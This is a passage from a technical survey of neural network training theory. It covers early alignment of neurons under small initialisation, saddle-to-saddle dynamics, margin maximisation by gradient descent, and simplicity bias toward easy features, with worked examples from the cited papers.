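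A stable rank of 2 reflects one direction for each class, but it does not by itself make the network a linear classifier. In the four-point example, the two directions are exactly opposite. When the directions are not exactly opposite, the boundary can bend where both groups of neurons are active.

The theorem also demands extremely small starting weights. With h hidden neurons, their scale must be at most of order

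$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{h}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{\sqrt{\mu}}\log n\right)$$

For μ = 0.6, the exponential factor is about 10⁻³ with four examples and 10⁻²⁵⁸ with a hundred. This condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary. Min and colleagues obtained results consistent with the theory on MNIST digits using ordinary Gaussian starting weights with small variance, which were not even balanced.

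In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) dropped the requirement that the classes be well separated. Their theorem covers both regression and classification, for almost every dataset drawn from a continuous distribution. The starting weights have size λ/√m, where m is the number of neurons, and each output weight must be at least as large as the length of the neuron's input weight vector. After a time proportional to log(1/λ), every neuron has either aligned with an extremal vector or become inactive, except possibly those that started out pointing almost exactly the wrong way.

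The main version of the theorem assumes that G has no saddle points, because a neuron can stay near one for an arbitrarily long time. This assumption always holds for inputs with two coordinates. It also held in earlier studies that followed all of training on particular datasets, most of which had only one or two extremal vectors. How small λ must be does not depend on the width of the network, so the theorem still applies as the number of neurons goes to infinity. But nobody has a general formula for how λ must shrink as the number of examples or the input dimension grows.

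Aligned neurons also grow at different speeds. A neuron that has settled at an extremum u grows at the rate |G(u)|, so neurons at the highest peak or deepest valley of G soon outgrow the rest. Suppose all neurons start with length 10⁻⁶ and one group grows at half the maximum rate. When the fastest neurons reach length 1, that group has reached only 10⁻³. Its contribution to the output is then about a millionth as large, because the contribution depends on the product of a and w.

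Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that this selection happens on general datasets, including ones that no hyperplane can separate. Only neurons at the global extrema of |G| become prominent, and they keep their directions while they grow to a constant size. Up to that point, a network of any width behaves like one with a single neuron for each global extremum. The proof requires a slightly smoothed ReLU, an odd number of input coordinates, and no training example almost perpendicular to any of the final directions. The requirement of an odd number is probably a technicality.

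Early alignment therefore favours few directions, and whether the resulting network is linear depends on where those directions lie. On XOR-like data, for example, G has four global extrema at right angles to one another, and the same process leads to a nonlinear network.

### Three points that a network of any width fails to fit

Alignment can also remove neurons that a network needs. Boursier and Flammarion proved this for a regression problem with three points arranged in a shallow V. One dataset that satisfies their conditions has inputs −0.95, 0 and 0.95 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons with biases can fit these points exactly, but gradient flow from small starting weights converges to the least-squares line, which is flat at height 0.7. The mean squared error stays at 0.18 no matter how wide the network is or how long it trains.

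With the extra coordinate for the bias, the inputs are (−0.95, 1), (0, 1) and (0.95, 1). All the targets are positive, and G has a single extremal vector, which points along the average of yx, here (0, 0.7). Every neuron with a positive output weight that is active on at least one point therefore turns towards (0, 1), where it is active on all three. The neurons with negative output weights stay close to zero. On the training points, the large neurons together behave like a single linear function, and as they grow, this function reaches the least-squares line.

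At the line, the remaining errors y − f are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A small neuron with response φ and a negative output weight could grow only if

$$0.3\,\varphi(-0.95) - 0.6\,\varphi(0) + 0.3\,\varphi(0.95)$$

were negative. But a ReLU response is convex, so its value at the middle point is never more than the average of its values at the outer points, and the expression is never negative. Adding such a neuron can only increase the loss or leave it unchanged. What would help is a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on one outer point and not on the other two. Many neurons of this kind were present at the start, but early alignment turned them all towards (0, 1).

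This does not contradict a 2018 theorem by Chizat and Bach, according to which training a two-layer network of unlimited width can reach the lowest possible loss. The theorem requires the neurons to keep covering every direction, which is guaranteed for differentiable activation functions and, as later work showed, for ReLU with an infinite dataset. With ReLU and finitely many examples, alignment can leave whole ranges of directions without neurons.

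The failure still occurs when the three points vary within small ranges. In another experiment, the data needed eight neurons, but the trained network ended up equivalent to one with five. Two changes avoid the failure in the three-point example. If the input weights start larger than the output weights, some output weights change sign early in training and the network fits the data. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero on its inactive side, also helps in very wide networks because no neuron becomes completely inactive. Boursier and Flammarion expect both changes to fail on more complicated data, and starting with larger input weights did fail in the experiment that needed eight neurons. They did not determine whether classification can fail in the same way.

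The least-squares line is the best fit a single neuron can give to these three points. If the middle target were just noise, the line might predict new data better than the V, even though it fits the training data poorly.

### From one saddle point to the next

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Setting all the weights to zero gives a saddle point, because the gradient for each neuron's input weights is multiplied by its output weight and vice versa. Training from small weights therefore starts near this saddle point, and early alignment happens while the network is still close to it.

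Once the aligned neurons have grown, they reduce the loss as far as they can by themselves. The gradient is then small again, and the loss curve flattens. The neurons that are still tiny now respond to the remaining errors y − f(x) instead of the labels, so G has new extrema. Some of these neurons align with the new extrema, grow, and reduce the loss to its next plateau. This repeating pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In the three-point example, training stops at the first plateau because no suitable neuron is left.

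Maennel and colleagues had already described training as growing a network one neuron at a time. The process adds one tiny neuron at an extremal vector, trains the network until nothing changes, and repeats. They proved that this process can produce every function reachable from vanishing starting weights. It can also produce functions that vanishing weights cannot reach, because a growing network can always receive a new neuron in a direction that alignment would have emptied of neurons. They suggested that realistic small weights lie between vanishing weights and a growing network, because some neurons do not have time to align before the loss starts to fall, and these can become useful later.

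In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this picture beyond fully connected networks. They measure simplicity by the number of units needed to express a function, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head (the part of a transformer that determines which other words to draw on). By this measure, ReLU networks become more complex by gradually adding kinks, and linear networks by gradually increasing in rank. Their explanation has three parts.

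Training can stall at points where the gradient is zero. If a narrow network is at such a point, we can widen it without changing the function it computes, either by adding a unit with zero weights or by duplicating a unit and dividing its output weight between the copies. The wider network's gradient is also zero. The best solution with one neuron therefore also exists in every larger network, usually as a saddle point.

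The second concerns the routes between these points. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. A wide network whose weights satisfy such constraints acts exactly like a narrower one. The set of weights that satisfy a given constraint is an invariant manifold, meaning that gradient flow that starts on it never leaves.

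Random starting weights do not satisfy any of these constraints exactly, so the third part has to explain why training stays close to such a manifold. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found two mechanisms. One occurs in two-layer linear networks, which first learn the strongest pattern of correlation between inputs and targets. All the neurons soon line up with that pattern, much as ReLU neurons line up with the highest peak of G.

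The other mechanism applies when a unit's response is quadratic in its weights, as in a simplified form of attention. Its growth roughly follows dv/dt = v², which makes a small initial lead much larger. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second has reached only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would have reached 0.9. So one unit grows while the rest stay near zero, and which one grows depends on the starting weights.

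The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which the group confirmed in simulations. Adding units barely changes the plateaus of a linear network, but it shortens those of simplified attention by bringing the largest starting values closer together. Making all correlations in the data equally strong removes every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortens the plateaus in simplified attention.

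The evidence is weaker for other networks. The results about stalling points and invariant manifolds hold for a broad class of architectures, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. The evidence for ReLU networks comes from simulations. Two-layer networks with the smooth activation tanh probably do not follow the pattern in general. Their neurons line up early in training, but proportional neurons do not stay proportional, so nothing guides the network to the one-neuron saddle point.

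Proofs for deeper networks and for attention mainly cover the first stage. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions in which a deep ReLU network can leave the saddle point at zero. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. At layer 16 this bound is a factor of two, which is a clear tendency towards low rank but much weaker than alignment with a single direction. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) shows that some weight matrices in an attention model collapse to rank one within a time of order log(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the starting weights. The weights that control attention stay of size ε throughout this stage.

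### How long the first plateau lasts

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep network stays near its first saddle point. A chain of single weights shows where their answer comes from. Suppose that the network multiplies a number x by r small weights, each equal to w, and by other weights whose product κ is of ordinary size. Its output is κwʳx. If x has variance 1 and its correlation with the target is Γ, gradient flow on the squared loss gives

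$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \kappa\, w^{r-1}\left(\Gamma - \kappa w^r\right) \approx \kappa\,\Gamma\, w^{r-1}$$

while w is small. With one small weight, w grows at a constant speed. With two, it grows exponentially. With three or more, each weight's gradient contains the product of at least two other tiny numbers, so growth is extremely slow at first. Solving the approximate equation with κΓ = 1 gives the time that w takes to reach 0.1:

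| Number of small layers | Time starting from 0.01 | Time starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

The main theorem shows the same scaling for full networks with a smooth activation that passes through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the escape time is proportional to 1/Γ for r = 1, to log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and to 1/(Γε^(r−2)) for larger r. Here Γ is the length of the average of yx. The number of small layers determines how the time depends on ε, while total depth and width affect only the constant in front. In simulations with one to six small layers, the group set that constant from one starting scale and accurately predicted the escape times at the others.

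Balanced initialisation relies on a conservation law. In linear and ReLU networks, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers never changes. With a smooth activation σ, this difference drifts at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is a neuron's weighted input, so the proof has to replace the law. That expression is tiny when z is close to zero, which let Rawal and DeWeese show that the layers stay nearly balanced until the network escapes.

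The theorem also proves that deep non-linear networks learn a linear function first. Close to zero, a smooth activation is almost a straight line, so the whole network is almost a linear function of its input and can learn only the linear part of the target. Even if the target combines several non-linear features, they all contribute to one growing linear signal, and the network leaves the saddle point only once rather than once for each feature.

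However, the theorem applies only under restrictive conditions. The inputs must have a symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, or satisfy a somewhat weaker condition, and the activation cannot be ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The target must also have a linear part. If Γ is zero, as it is for XOR labels on symmetric clusters, the theorem does not determine when the network escapes.

### When the starting weights are large

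The derivation of early alignment fails in two places when the starting weights are large. First, the initial outputs are no longer close to zero, so D depends on every neuron and the neurons no longer move independently. Second, the neurons can affect the output without growing first. In the four-point example, the second coordinate of each neuron keeps its starting value during the early phase. This is harmless if that value is a millionth, but if it is around 1, the network can fit all four labels while its neurons still point in many directions.

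In very wide networks with large starting weights, training enters the kernel regime, where the neurons hardly change direction. Gradient descent then provably reaches zero training loss, so the three-point failure does not occur. But the network is limited to the features it started with, and it may predict new data poorly. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that an intermediate scale may be the best compromise in practice, although it is harder to analyse than either extreme.

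Saddle-to-saddle dynamics fade gradually as the starting weights grow. In simulations by Zhang, Saxe and Latham, larger random weights made the plateaus shorter and less distinct, but at intermediate scales the networks still learned roughly in order of complexity. In their account, the dynamics depend on the weights' distance from an invariant manifold, not only on their size. Large random weights are almost always far from any such manifold. But when they started a linear network from large weights of low rank, all the plateaus except the initial one still appeared.

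## When the finished network is still linear

A network that starts out linear can develop a nonlinear decision boundary later in training, depending on the loss, the data and the starting weights. The theory is most complete for data that a linear rule fits perfectly or up to random noise.

### How gradient descent finds the largest margin

As mentioned earlier, gradient descent with the logistic loss turns a linear classifier w·x towards the largest margin, although growing in any separating direction would also bring the loss to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the precise result. For every separable dataset, every starting point and any sufficiently small step size,

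$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 on every example. This vector points in the direction with the largest margin. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t, so ŵ eventually dominates.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once u is large, an example with y(w·x) = u contributes a term of size about e^(−u) to the gradient. As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, contribute far more than the rest, so w ends up consisting almost entirely of their contributions.

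A small dataset has three positive examples at (1, 2), (1, −1) and (4, 2), and three negative ones at their reflections through the origin. If w starts at zero, all six examples have equal weight, so w first moves along the average of yx, which is (2, 1). That direction already classifies everything correctly, but the point (1, −1) is only 0.45 from the boundary. A horizontal w gives the largest possible margin, which is 1. By the time w reaches (10, 0), the example at (4, 2) has about 10⁻¹³ times the weight of the one at (1, 2), and the support vectors (1, 2) and (1, −1) determine the direction.

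The direction of w converges very slowly. In this example, gradient flow gives w ≈ (log t − 0.46, 0.23) for large t. The angle between w and the best direction is 2.1 degrees at time 1,000 and still 1.0 degree at time 1,000,000, although the loss has fallen from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. In general, the distance to the best direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t and the loss as 1/t. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. The loss on held-out data may rise at the same time, because larger weights increase the loss on examples the network still misclassifies.

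The theorem treats classifiers without a separate bias term. Adding a constant coordinate to the inputs restores the bias, but gradient descent then maximises the margin in the enlarged space, which can give a slightly different boundary. The theorem also applies only to gradient descent. Adaptive methods such as Adam can converge to other directions.

### Stationary points of the margin in ReLU networks

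Part of this argument extends to deep networks. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For the exponential loss summed over the examples, they defined a smoothed margin,

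$$\tilde{\gamma}(\theta) = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L}(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^{L}}$$

and proved that it never decreases under gradient flow once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is correct. It differs from the ordinary normalised margin by at most log n/‖θ‖^L, and this gap vanishes as the weights grow. Similar results hold for the logistic loss.

However, the theorem guarantees only that the weights approach the direction of a stationary point, where the first-order conditions for the largest margin hold. Any such point has the largest margin for a linear classifier, but for a network, a completely different arrangement of neurons may have a much larger one. The network at the stationary point may also have a curved decision boundary.

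The first-order conditions still reveal something about the neurons. In a two-layer network with activation φ, they require

$$w_j = a_j \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \varphi'(w_j\cdot x_i)\, x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where λ_i is zero except for the examples with the smallest margin. The right-hand side depends on w_j only through the side of the neuron's hyperplane on which each example lies. Two neurons with the same output weight that divide the examples in the same way must therefore be identical. The shape of the final boundary depends on how many different divisions survive training.

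Lyu and Li also trained convolutional networks on MNIST. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, but reached only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 1.2 × 10⁻³ and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Their proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, and for gradient descent with finite steps it requires a smooth network.

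### A guarantee that does not depend on width

A network can predict well on separable data whether or not it is linear. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues proved this in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) for a two-layer network with leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1. Half of its 2k neurons have output weight v and the other half have −v. SGD trains only the input weights, one example at a time. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is zero when y f(x) is at least 1, so SGD makes no update on such examples.

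Scale the inputs to length at most 1, let γ be the margin of a linear classifier that separates the data, and set v = 1/√(2k). The proof compares two ways of measuring the network's progress:

- Consider an ideal network whose neurons all point along the separating direction or directly opposite to it, according to the sign of their output weights. Each update with learning rate η moves the weights at least ηαγ towards this ideal, because every example agrees with the separating direction and the slope of φ is never below α.
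- Each update increases the squared length of the weights by at most 2η + η², because SGD updates only on examples where y f(x) is below 1.

After t updates from weights near zero, the weights have moved at least tηαγ in the ideal direction, but their total length is at most √(t(2η + η²)). The first quantity cannot exceed the second, so

$$t \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2\gamma^2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\eta}\right)$$

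The full theorem adds terms for the starting weights, and these terms are also independent of width if the starting weights shrink as 1/√(2k). Width cancels because a wider network has more neurons but each one moves less. With γ = 0.1, α = 0.5 and η = 1, SGD makes at most 1,200 updates at any width.

The limit on updates also bounds the test error. Anyone who knows the starting weights and the sequence of examples that caused updates can reconstruct the final network. The remaining training examples then act as a test set, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If M is the maximum number of updates, the test error is at most (8M/n) log(n/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For M = 1,200 and 99% confidence, the error is below 18% with a million training examples and at most about 2% with ten million. These bounds are loose, but they hold for every width, even though a sufficiently wide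 network could fit the same training data and misclassify new examples.

Brutzkus and colleagues trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons on 3,000 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5, taken from a set of 4,000 that a linear classifier can separate. All of the networks reached zero training loss and classified the other 1,000 images well.

The proof fails for ordinary ReLU, whose slope can be zero. Suppose the inputs are d perpendicular unit vectors, all labelled +1. If no neuron with a positive output weight is active on one of them at the start, none ever will be, and SGD never learns that example. With 1,000 inputs and five such neurons, SGD almost certainly fails to learn at least one example. With 20 such neurons, the probability is below 0.1%, because a wider network is more likely to start with at least one of them active on every example.

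### When the boundary is straight

The guarantee on test error does not imply that the learned classifier is linear. In *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) studied the decision boundary of the same kind of network, trained with the logistic loss. They trained 100 neurons on separable points in the plane. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, the neurons formed two tight clusters and the boundary was straight. With a standard deviation of 30, there were no clusters and the boundary was curved, even though the data were separable.

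Two clusters produce a straight boundary for a simple reason. If every neuron with a positive output weight equals w and every one with a negative output weight equals u, the network computes

$$f(x) = kv\,\bigl(\varphi(w\cdot x) - \varphi(u\cdot x)\bigr)$$

Leaky ReLU always increases, so f(x) is positive exactly when w·x is larger than u·x. The boundary is the hyperplane (w − u)·x = 0, even though f can have kinks elsewhere. With ordinary ReLU, f is zero wherever both w·x and u·x are negative, so the argument fails.

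Sarussi and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If each neuron lies within a distance r of its cluster's average, the network agrees with a linear classifier except possibly on inputs with |(w̄ − ū)·x| < 2r‖x‖, where w̄ and ū are the two cluster averages. These inputs form a wedge around the linear classifier's boundary. In experiments on Gaussian data and on pairs of MNIST classes, the fraction of training and test points inside the wedge fell to zero with small starting weights but not with large ones.

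They also gave a condition under which the clusters form: from some time onwards, all neurons with the same output sign put each training example on the same side of their hyperplanes, by at least a fixed amount. By the first-order conditions above, these neurons then converge to a single direction, even if the angles between them were large before. The condition held in several of their experiments. But it concerns the course of training, so we cannot use it to predict from the data alone which datasets will lead to a linear boundary.

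### Symmetric data and three extra points

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, replaced that condition with one on the data: for every training example (x, y), the mirror image (−x, −y) is also in the training set. For separable data of this kind, they proved that a leaky ReLU network trained by gradient flow from sufficiently small weights converges in direction to

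$$f(x) = \frac{1+\alpha}{4}\; w^*\cdot x$$

where w* is the unit vector with the largest linear margin. Both the boundary and the output are linear. With m neurons, the probability of this outcome is at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), or 99.8% for ten neurons. The theorem also needs mild technical conditions, and it does not specify how small the starting weights must be.

The six-point example above has this symmetry. During early alignment, the neurons turn towards (2, 1) or directly away from it, so the network behaves like one with two neurons. As training continues, these two directions rotate until they lie along the horizontal axis, the direction with the largest margin. Early alignment therefore makes the network linear, and the late phase of training determines which linear classifier it becomes.

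On symmetric data, a linear function also has the largest margin among all functions the network can compute. Given any network f, we can pair each neuron with one that has the opposite input and output weights, rescaling the weights to keep their total squared length the same. The new network computes ½(f(x) − f(−x)), which is linear because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z. Its margin on each example is the average of the old margins at x and −x, so the smallest margin cannot fall. But some symmetric datasets also have non-linear stationary points with smaller margins, so Lyu and colleagues had to follow the whole path of training rather than rely on the late-phase theorem.

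When the data are not symmetric, a linear classifier reached by training need not have the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues showed that adding three positive examples to any separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier even though no linear classifier has the largest margin. The first new example lies far out along w*. The other two lie far out in opposite directions along the boundary, just on its positive side.

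The distant example dominates the average of yx and so aligns the neurons with w*. It also makes the neurons with positive output weights grow faster, because they respond to it with slope 1, while neurons pointing the opposite way respond with slope α. The network becomes equivalent to a single neuron, ½φ(w*·x), which separates the data but gives the two side examples very small outputs. Neurons pointing sideways could give those examples much larger outputs for the same total weight, but early alignment has left no neurons in those directions.

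### Too many noisy examples to fit

In all these classification results, the network fits the training labels. In regression with noisy targets, training may stop before the network fits them. This happens when the number of training examples exceeds what Boursier and Flammarion (2025) call the optimisation threshold in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their targets follow a linear rule plus independent noise, y = x·β* + η, and the network minimises the squared loss by gradient flow.

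They proved that there is a threshold of order d³ log d such that, for any larger number of examples n and any number of neurons m, the network converges to

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; \beta_+\cdot x) - \max(0,\; -\beta_-\cdot x)$$

with probability 1 − O(d²/n + 2^(−m)). Here β₊ is the ordinary least-squares fit to the examples with x·β* ≥ 0, and β₋ is the fit to the rest. Both approach β* as n grows, so the function becomes almost linear. The training error stays close to the noise level, even if the network has far more neurons than there are examples.

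The proof extends the earlier mirror-image argument from fixed datasets to random ones. If x and −x are equally likely, the expected direction of turning is the same for every neuron, apart from the sign of its output weight. A finite sample deviates from this expectation by order √(d log n/n), so with enough examples, all neurons turn towards nearly the same direction or its opposite.

From then on, the neurons with positive output weights are active on one half of the data and those with negative output weights on the other. On each half, the network is a linear function of x, so it can do no better than the least-squares fit. No neurons are left to bend the function towards individual noisy targets. With few examples, by contrast, many more directions can attract neurons. For n perpendicular inputs, the number is of order 2ⁿ, or about a million for 20 examples.

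The theorem requires several conditions:

- The inputs have a continuous, symmetric distribution with light tails and a covariance close to the identity, and the noise has a finite fourth moment.
- No inputs lie close to the hyperplane x·β* = 0. There must be a gap of at least c‖x‖/√d in |x·β*| for some constant c. This is the most restrictive condition, and ordinary Gaussian inputs violate it.
- The starting weights have a scale of at most order 1/d, and each output weight is at least twice as large as the length of the neuron's input weight vector.

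Boursier and Flammarion tested whether the effect still occurs when some of these conditions fail, using Gaussian inputs and ordinary Gaussian starting weights. They trained networks of 10,000 neurons on inputs with five coordinates, using eight million SGD steps and a noise variance of 0.09. With small training sets, the networks fitted every target and predicted new data poorly. Above a threshold of about 3,000 examples, their test error was only slightly higher than that of least squares. The share of neurons whose absolute cosine similarity with the least-squares direction was below 0.9 fell from 69% at 500 examples to 9% at 5,000. The few unaligned neurons grew and fitted a handful of points, but had little effect on predictions.

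With ten coordinates, the networks stopped fitting the data exactly at around 10,000 examples but came close to least squares only at around 80,000. These figures are roughly 3 and 27 times the threshold of 3,000 for five coordinates, while d³ log d grows by a factor of about 11 when d doubles from 5 to 10. The experiments therefore confirm that the threshold rises steeply with dimension but do not establish the exponent.

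Another possible explanation is that finite learning rates make exact fits unstable, as Qiao and colleagues argued in 2024 for one-dimensional inputs. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion continued training one network on 8,000 examples while lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The training loss fell only from about 0.082 to just above 0.0815, which suggests that the network had settled near a stationary point and that large steps were not preventing a better fit.

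The effect also appeared with the smooth activation GeLU, under both SGD and Adam. In theory, infinitely wide networks with smooth activations fit the data exactly, but GeLU networks with 10,000 neurons already failed to do so at 500 examples. Boursier and Flammarion suggest that this is because GeLU is nearly linear around zero, where the neurons start. They also point to similar transitions in image generators, which memorise small training sets but not large ones, though it is unclear whether early alignment is the cause there.

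### When stopping short helps and when it hurts

Stopping at a linear fit helps when the part of the targets left unfitted is noise. Least squares has an excess error of order d/n, which vanishes as the training set grows. In a fixed dimension, networks that fit noisy targets exactly usually keep some excess error however many examples they have, and in some cases that error grows with more examples. Engineers often avoid this by ending training early, but beyond the threshold the network avoids it without early stopping.

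The same behaviour causes error when the part the network leaves unfitted belongs to the true rule. In the earlier example of three points in a shallow V, a network of any width settles on a flat line, so it never learns the dip even if the dip is real. Repeated measurements at the same three inputs do not help if the average target at each input stays the same, because the network then follows the same path to the same line.

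A non-linear target does not always cause this failure. Boursier and Flammarion also generated targets from a network of five ReLU neurons and added noise. Large training sets again prevented an exact fit, but the test error came close to the noise level, so the trained network had learned the non-linear rule. The transition was slower than for a linear target. The target probably gave the neurons several useful directions to align with at the start. The risk is greatest when part of the rule has no such direction, as in the V.

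The training loss alone is not enough to determine which case applies. If the targets have a noise variance of 0.09, even the best predictor would have a loss near 0.09. A plateau at that level means the network has missed part of the rule if the targets have no noise.

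## When a simple feature competes with a more complex one

In many tasks, several features predict the label. To tell white swans from bears, a classifier could use colour, which fails on polar bears, or shape, which is harder to learn but almost always right. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets with features of known complexity and tested which ones trained networks use.

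### Slabs and the randomisation test

Each coordinate in the synthetic datasets is one of a few types. On a linear coordinate, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. A k-slab coordinate has k bands that alternate between the classes. With five slabs, one class occupies the middle band and the two outermost ones, and the other class occupies the two in between, so separating them takes four thresholds. The group measured a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. The group also rotated the data at random so that no feature matched a single input of the network.

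To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, the group replaced the values of one set of coordinates in each test example with those of another example chosen at random. The new values look normal but contain no information about the label. The group then measured the AUC, which is 1 if the network's output ranks every positive example above every negative one and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

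| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC after randomising the simplest feature | AUC after randomising all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear coordinate | 249 five-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 five-slab coordinate | 249 seven-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digit | CIFAR-10 photograph | 0.50 to 0.53 | 1.00 |

The networks in the first two rows had 2,000 hidden neurons. Every coordinate predicted the label perfectly by itself, but the networks used one and ignored 249 others. In a smaller network, randomising the slabs did not change the distribution of the outputs, so the network was just as confident when the slabs contradicted the linear coordinate. Networks could learn the slabs, reaching 100% accuracy from the same number of examples once the group removed the simplest coordinate.

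Early alignment explains part of this. The bands of a slab are symmetric around zero, so the average of yx points along the linear coordinate, and neurons turn toward that average at the start of training. This is not enough to explain the second row, where the average is zero along both kinds of coordinate. The theory of early alignment also assumes small starting weights, but Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour when they multiplied the usual starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10. The behaviour also persisted with dropout, weight penalties, other activation functions and Adam, although Adam learns a different boundary on some similar data.

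Starting from a network that already used the slabs did help. After further training on data with a linear coordinate, the network still used the slabs to some extent but had also begun to use the linear coordinate.

### Digits joined to photographs

For the third row of the table, the group placed a handwritten digit above a photograph in each image. One class paired the digit 0 with automobiles, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard convolutional networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. The photographs alone were almost enough too, since one of these networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling automobiles from trucks without the digits.

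Ignoring the other features makes a network easier to fool. On the slab data, a classifier that averaged the votes of all d coordinates would have a margin of order √d, and an attacker would have to alter many coordinates to change its answer. A shift of about 1 along the linear coordinate was enough to fool the trained networks. The group also searched for a single small change that would mislead a network on most of the joined images. For DenseNet121, 99.3% of this change fell on the digit pixels. Training on deliberately altered images made the networks harder to fool, but they still used only the digits.

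Longer training does not seem to solve the problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained networks on a version in which the digit revealed the class only in the training data, and accuracy on data without this cue did not rise later in training.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that did get networks to use the photographs. The method trains a series of networks and prevents each one from using the main weight directions of its predecessors. The first networks learned the overall shapes of the digits, later ones learned finer details, and the last ones began to use the photographs. Swapping the photographs between classes caused almost no errors in the first networks but an error rate above 60% in late ones.

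A linear classifier applied to the middle layers identified the vehicle 65% of the time in early rounds and 69% in late ones. The early networks may therefore have encoded some information about the photographs that did not affect their outputs, although the classifier was large enough to have learned part of the task itself.

The method did not work as well in larger networks. In a test of transferring features from ImageNet to a different set of photographs, ensembles built this way reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting weights. The new weight directions were different but probably encoded much the same features.

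### Why the slab weights hardly grow

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for one linear and one three-slab coordinate. The first coordinate equals the label y. The second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1, with equal probability, for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The network has k ReLU neurons whose output weights v_j are fixed at ±1/√k, and gradient descent trains the input weights with the hinge loss. After a constant number of steps, with high probability, the test error is at most 1/poly(d), and every neuron has

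$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk\log d}}\right)$$

where w₁ⱼ is the weight on the linear coordinate and w₂ⱼ the weight on the slab. The linear weight is larger by a factor of order √d, ignoring logarithms.

The proof compares the gradients of the two weights. As long as y f(x) is below 1 for every example, the hinge loss gives all examples the same importance, so each step with learning rate η adds ηv_j times the average of yx, counting only the examples on which the neuron is active. On the linear coordinate, yx₁ equals 1 for every example, so all the contributions have the same sign. A neuron is active on about half of the examples, so its linear weight changes by ηv_j/2 at every step. On the slab coordinate, the contributions of the two outer bands have opposite signs:

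$$\Delta w_{2j} = \frac{\eta v_j}{4}\Bigl[P(\text{active}\mid x_2 = 1) - P(\text{active}\mid x_2 = -1)\Bigr]$$

A neuron with a tiny slab weight is active almost equally often on both bands, so the difference is close to zero and the slab weight hardly grows. Meanwhile, the linear weight approaches 2v_j after about 4/η steps. At that point, y f(x) is close to 1 on all the examples, and training on the hinge loss hardly changes the weights any further.

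The theorem does not determine what would happen if training continued past that point with the logistic loss, whose gradient never vanishes. It also requires a fresh batch of examples at every step, at least order d² examples in total, and small Gaussian starting weights with variance 1/(dk log⁴ d). With a learning rate of 1, the explicit constants in the proof require d to be larger than 10^5,500, while the experiments show the same behaviour with 50 coordinates.

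### A less accurate feature can win

So far, every feature has predicted the label perfectly, so a classifier can ignore most of them without losing accuracy on new data from the same source. Shah and colleagues then made the linear coordinate less reliable. For 10% of the examples, its value lay between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label, which limits any classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy. The other 49 coordinates were seven-slabs that still predicted the label perfectly.

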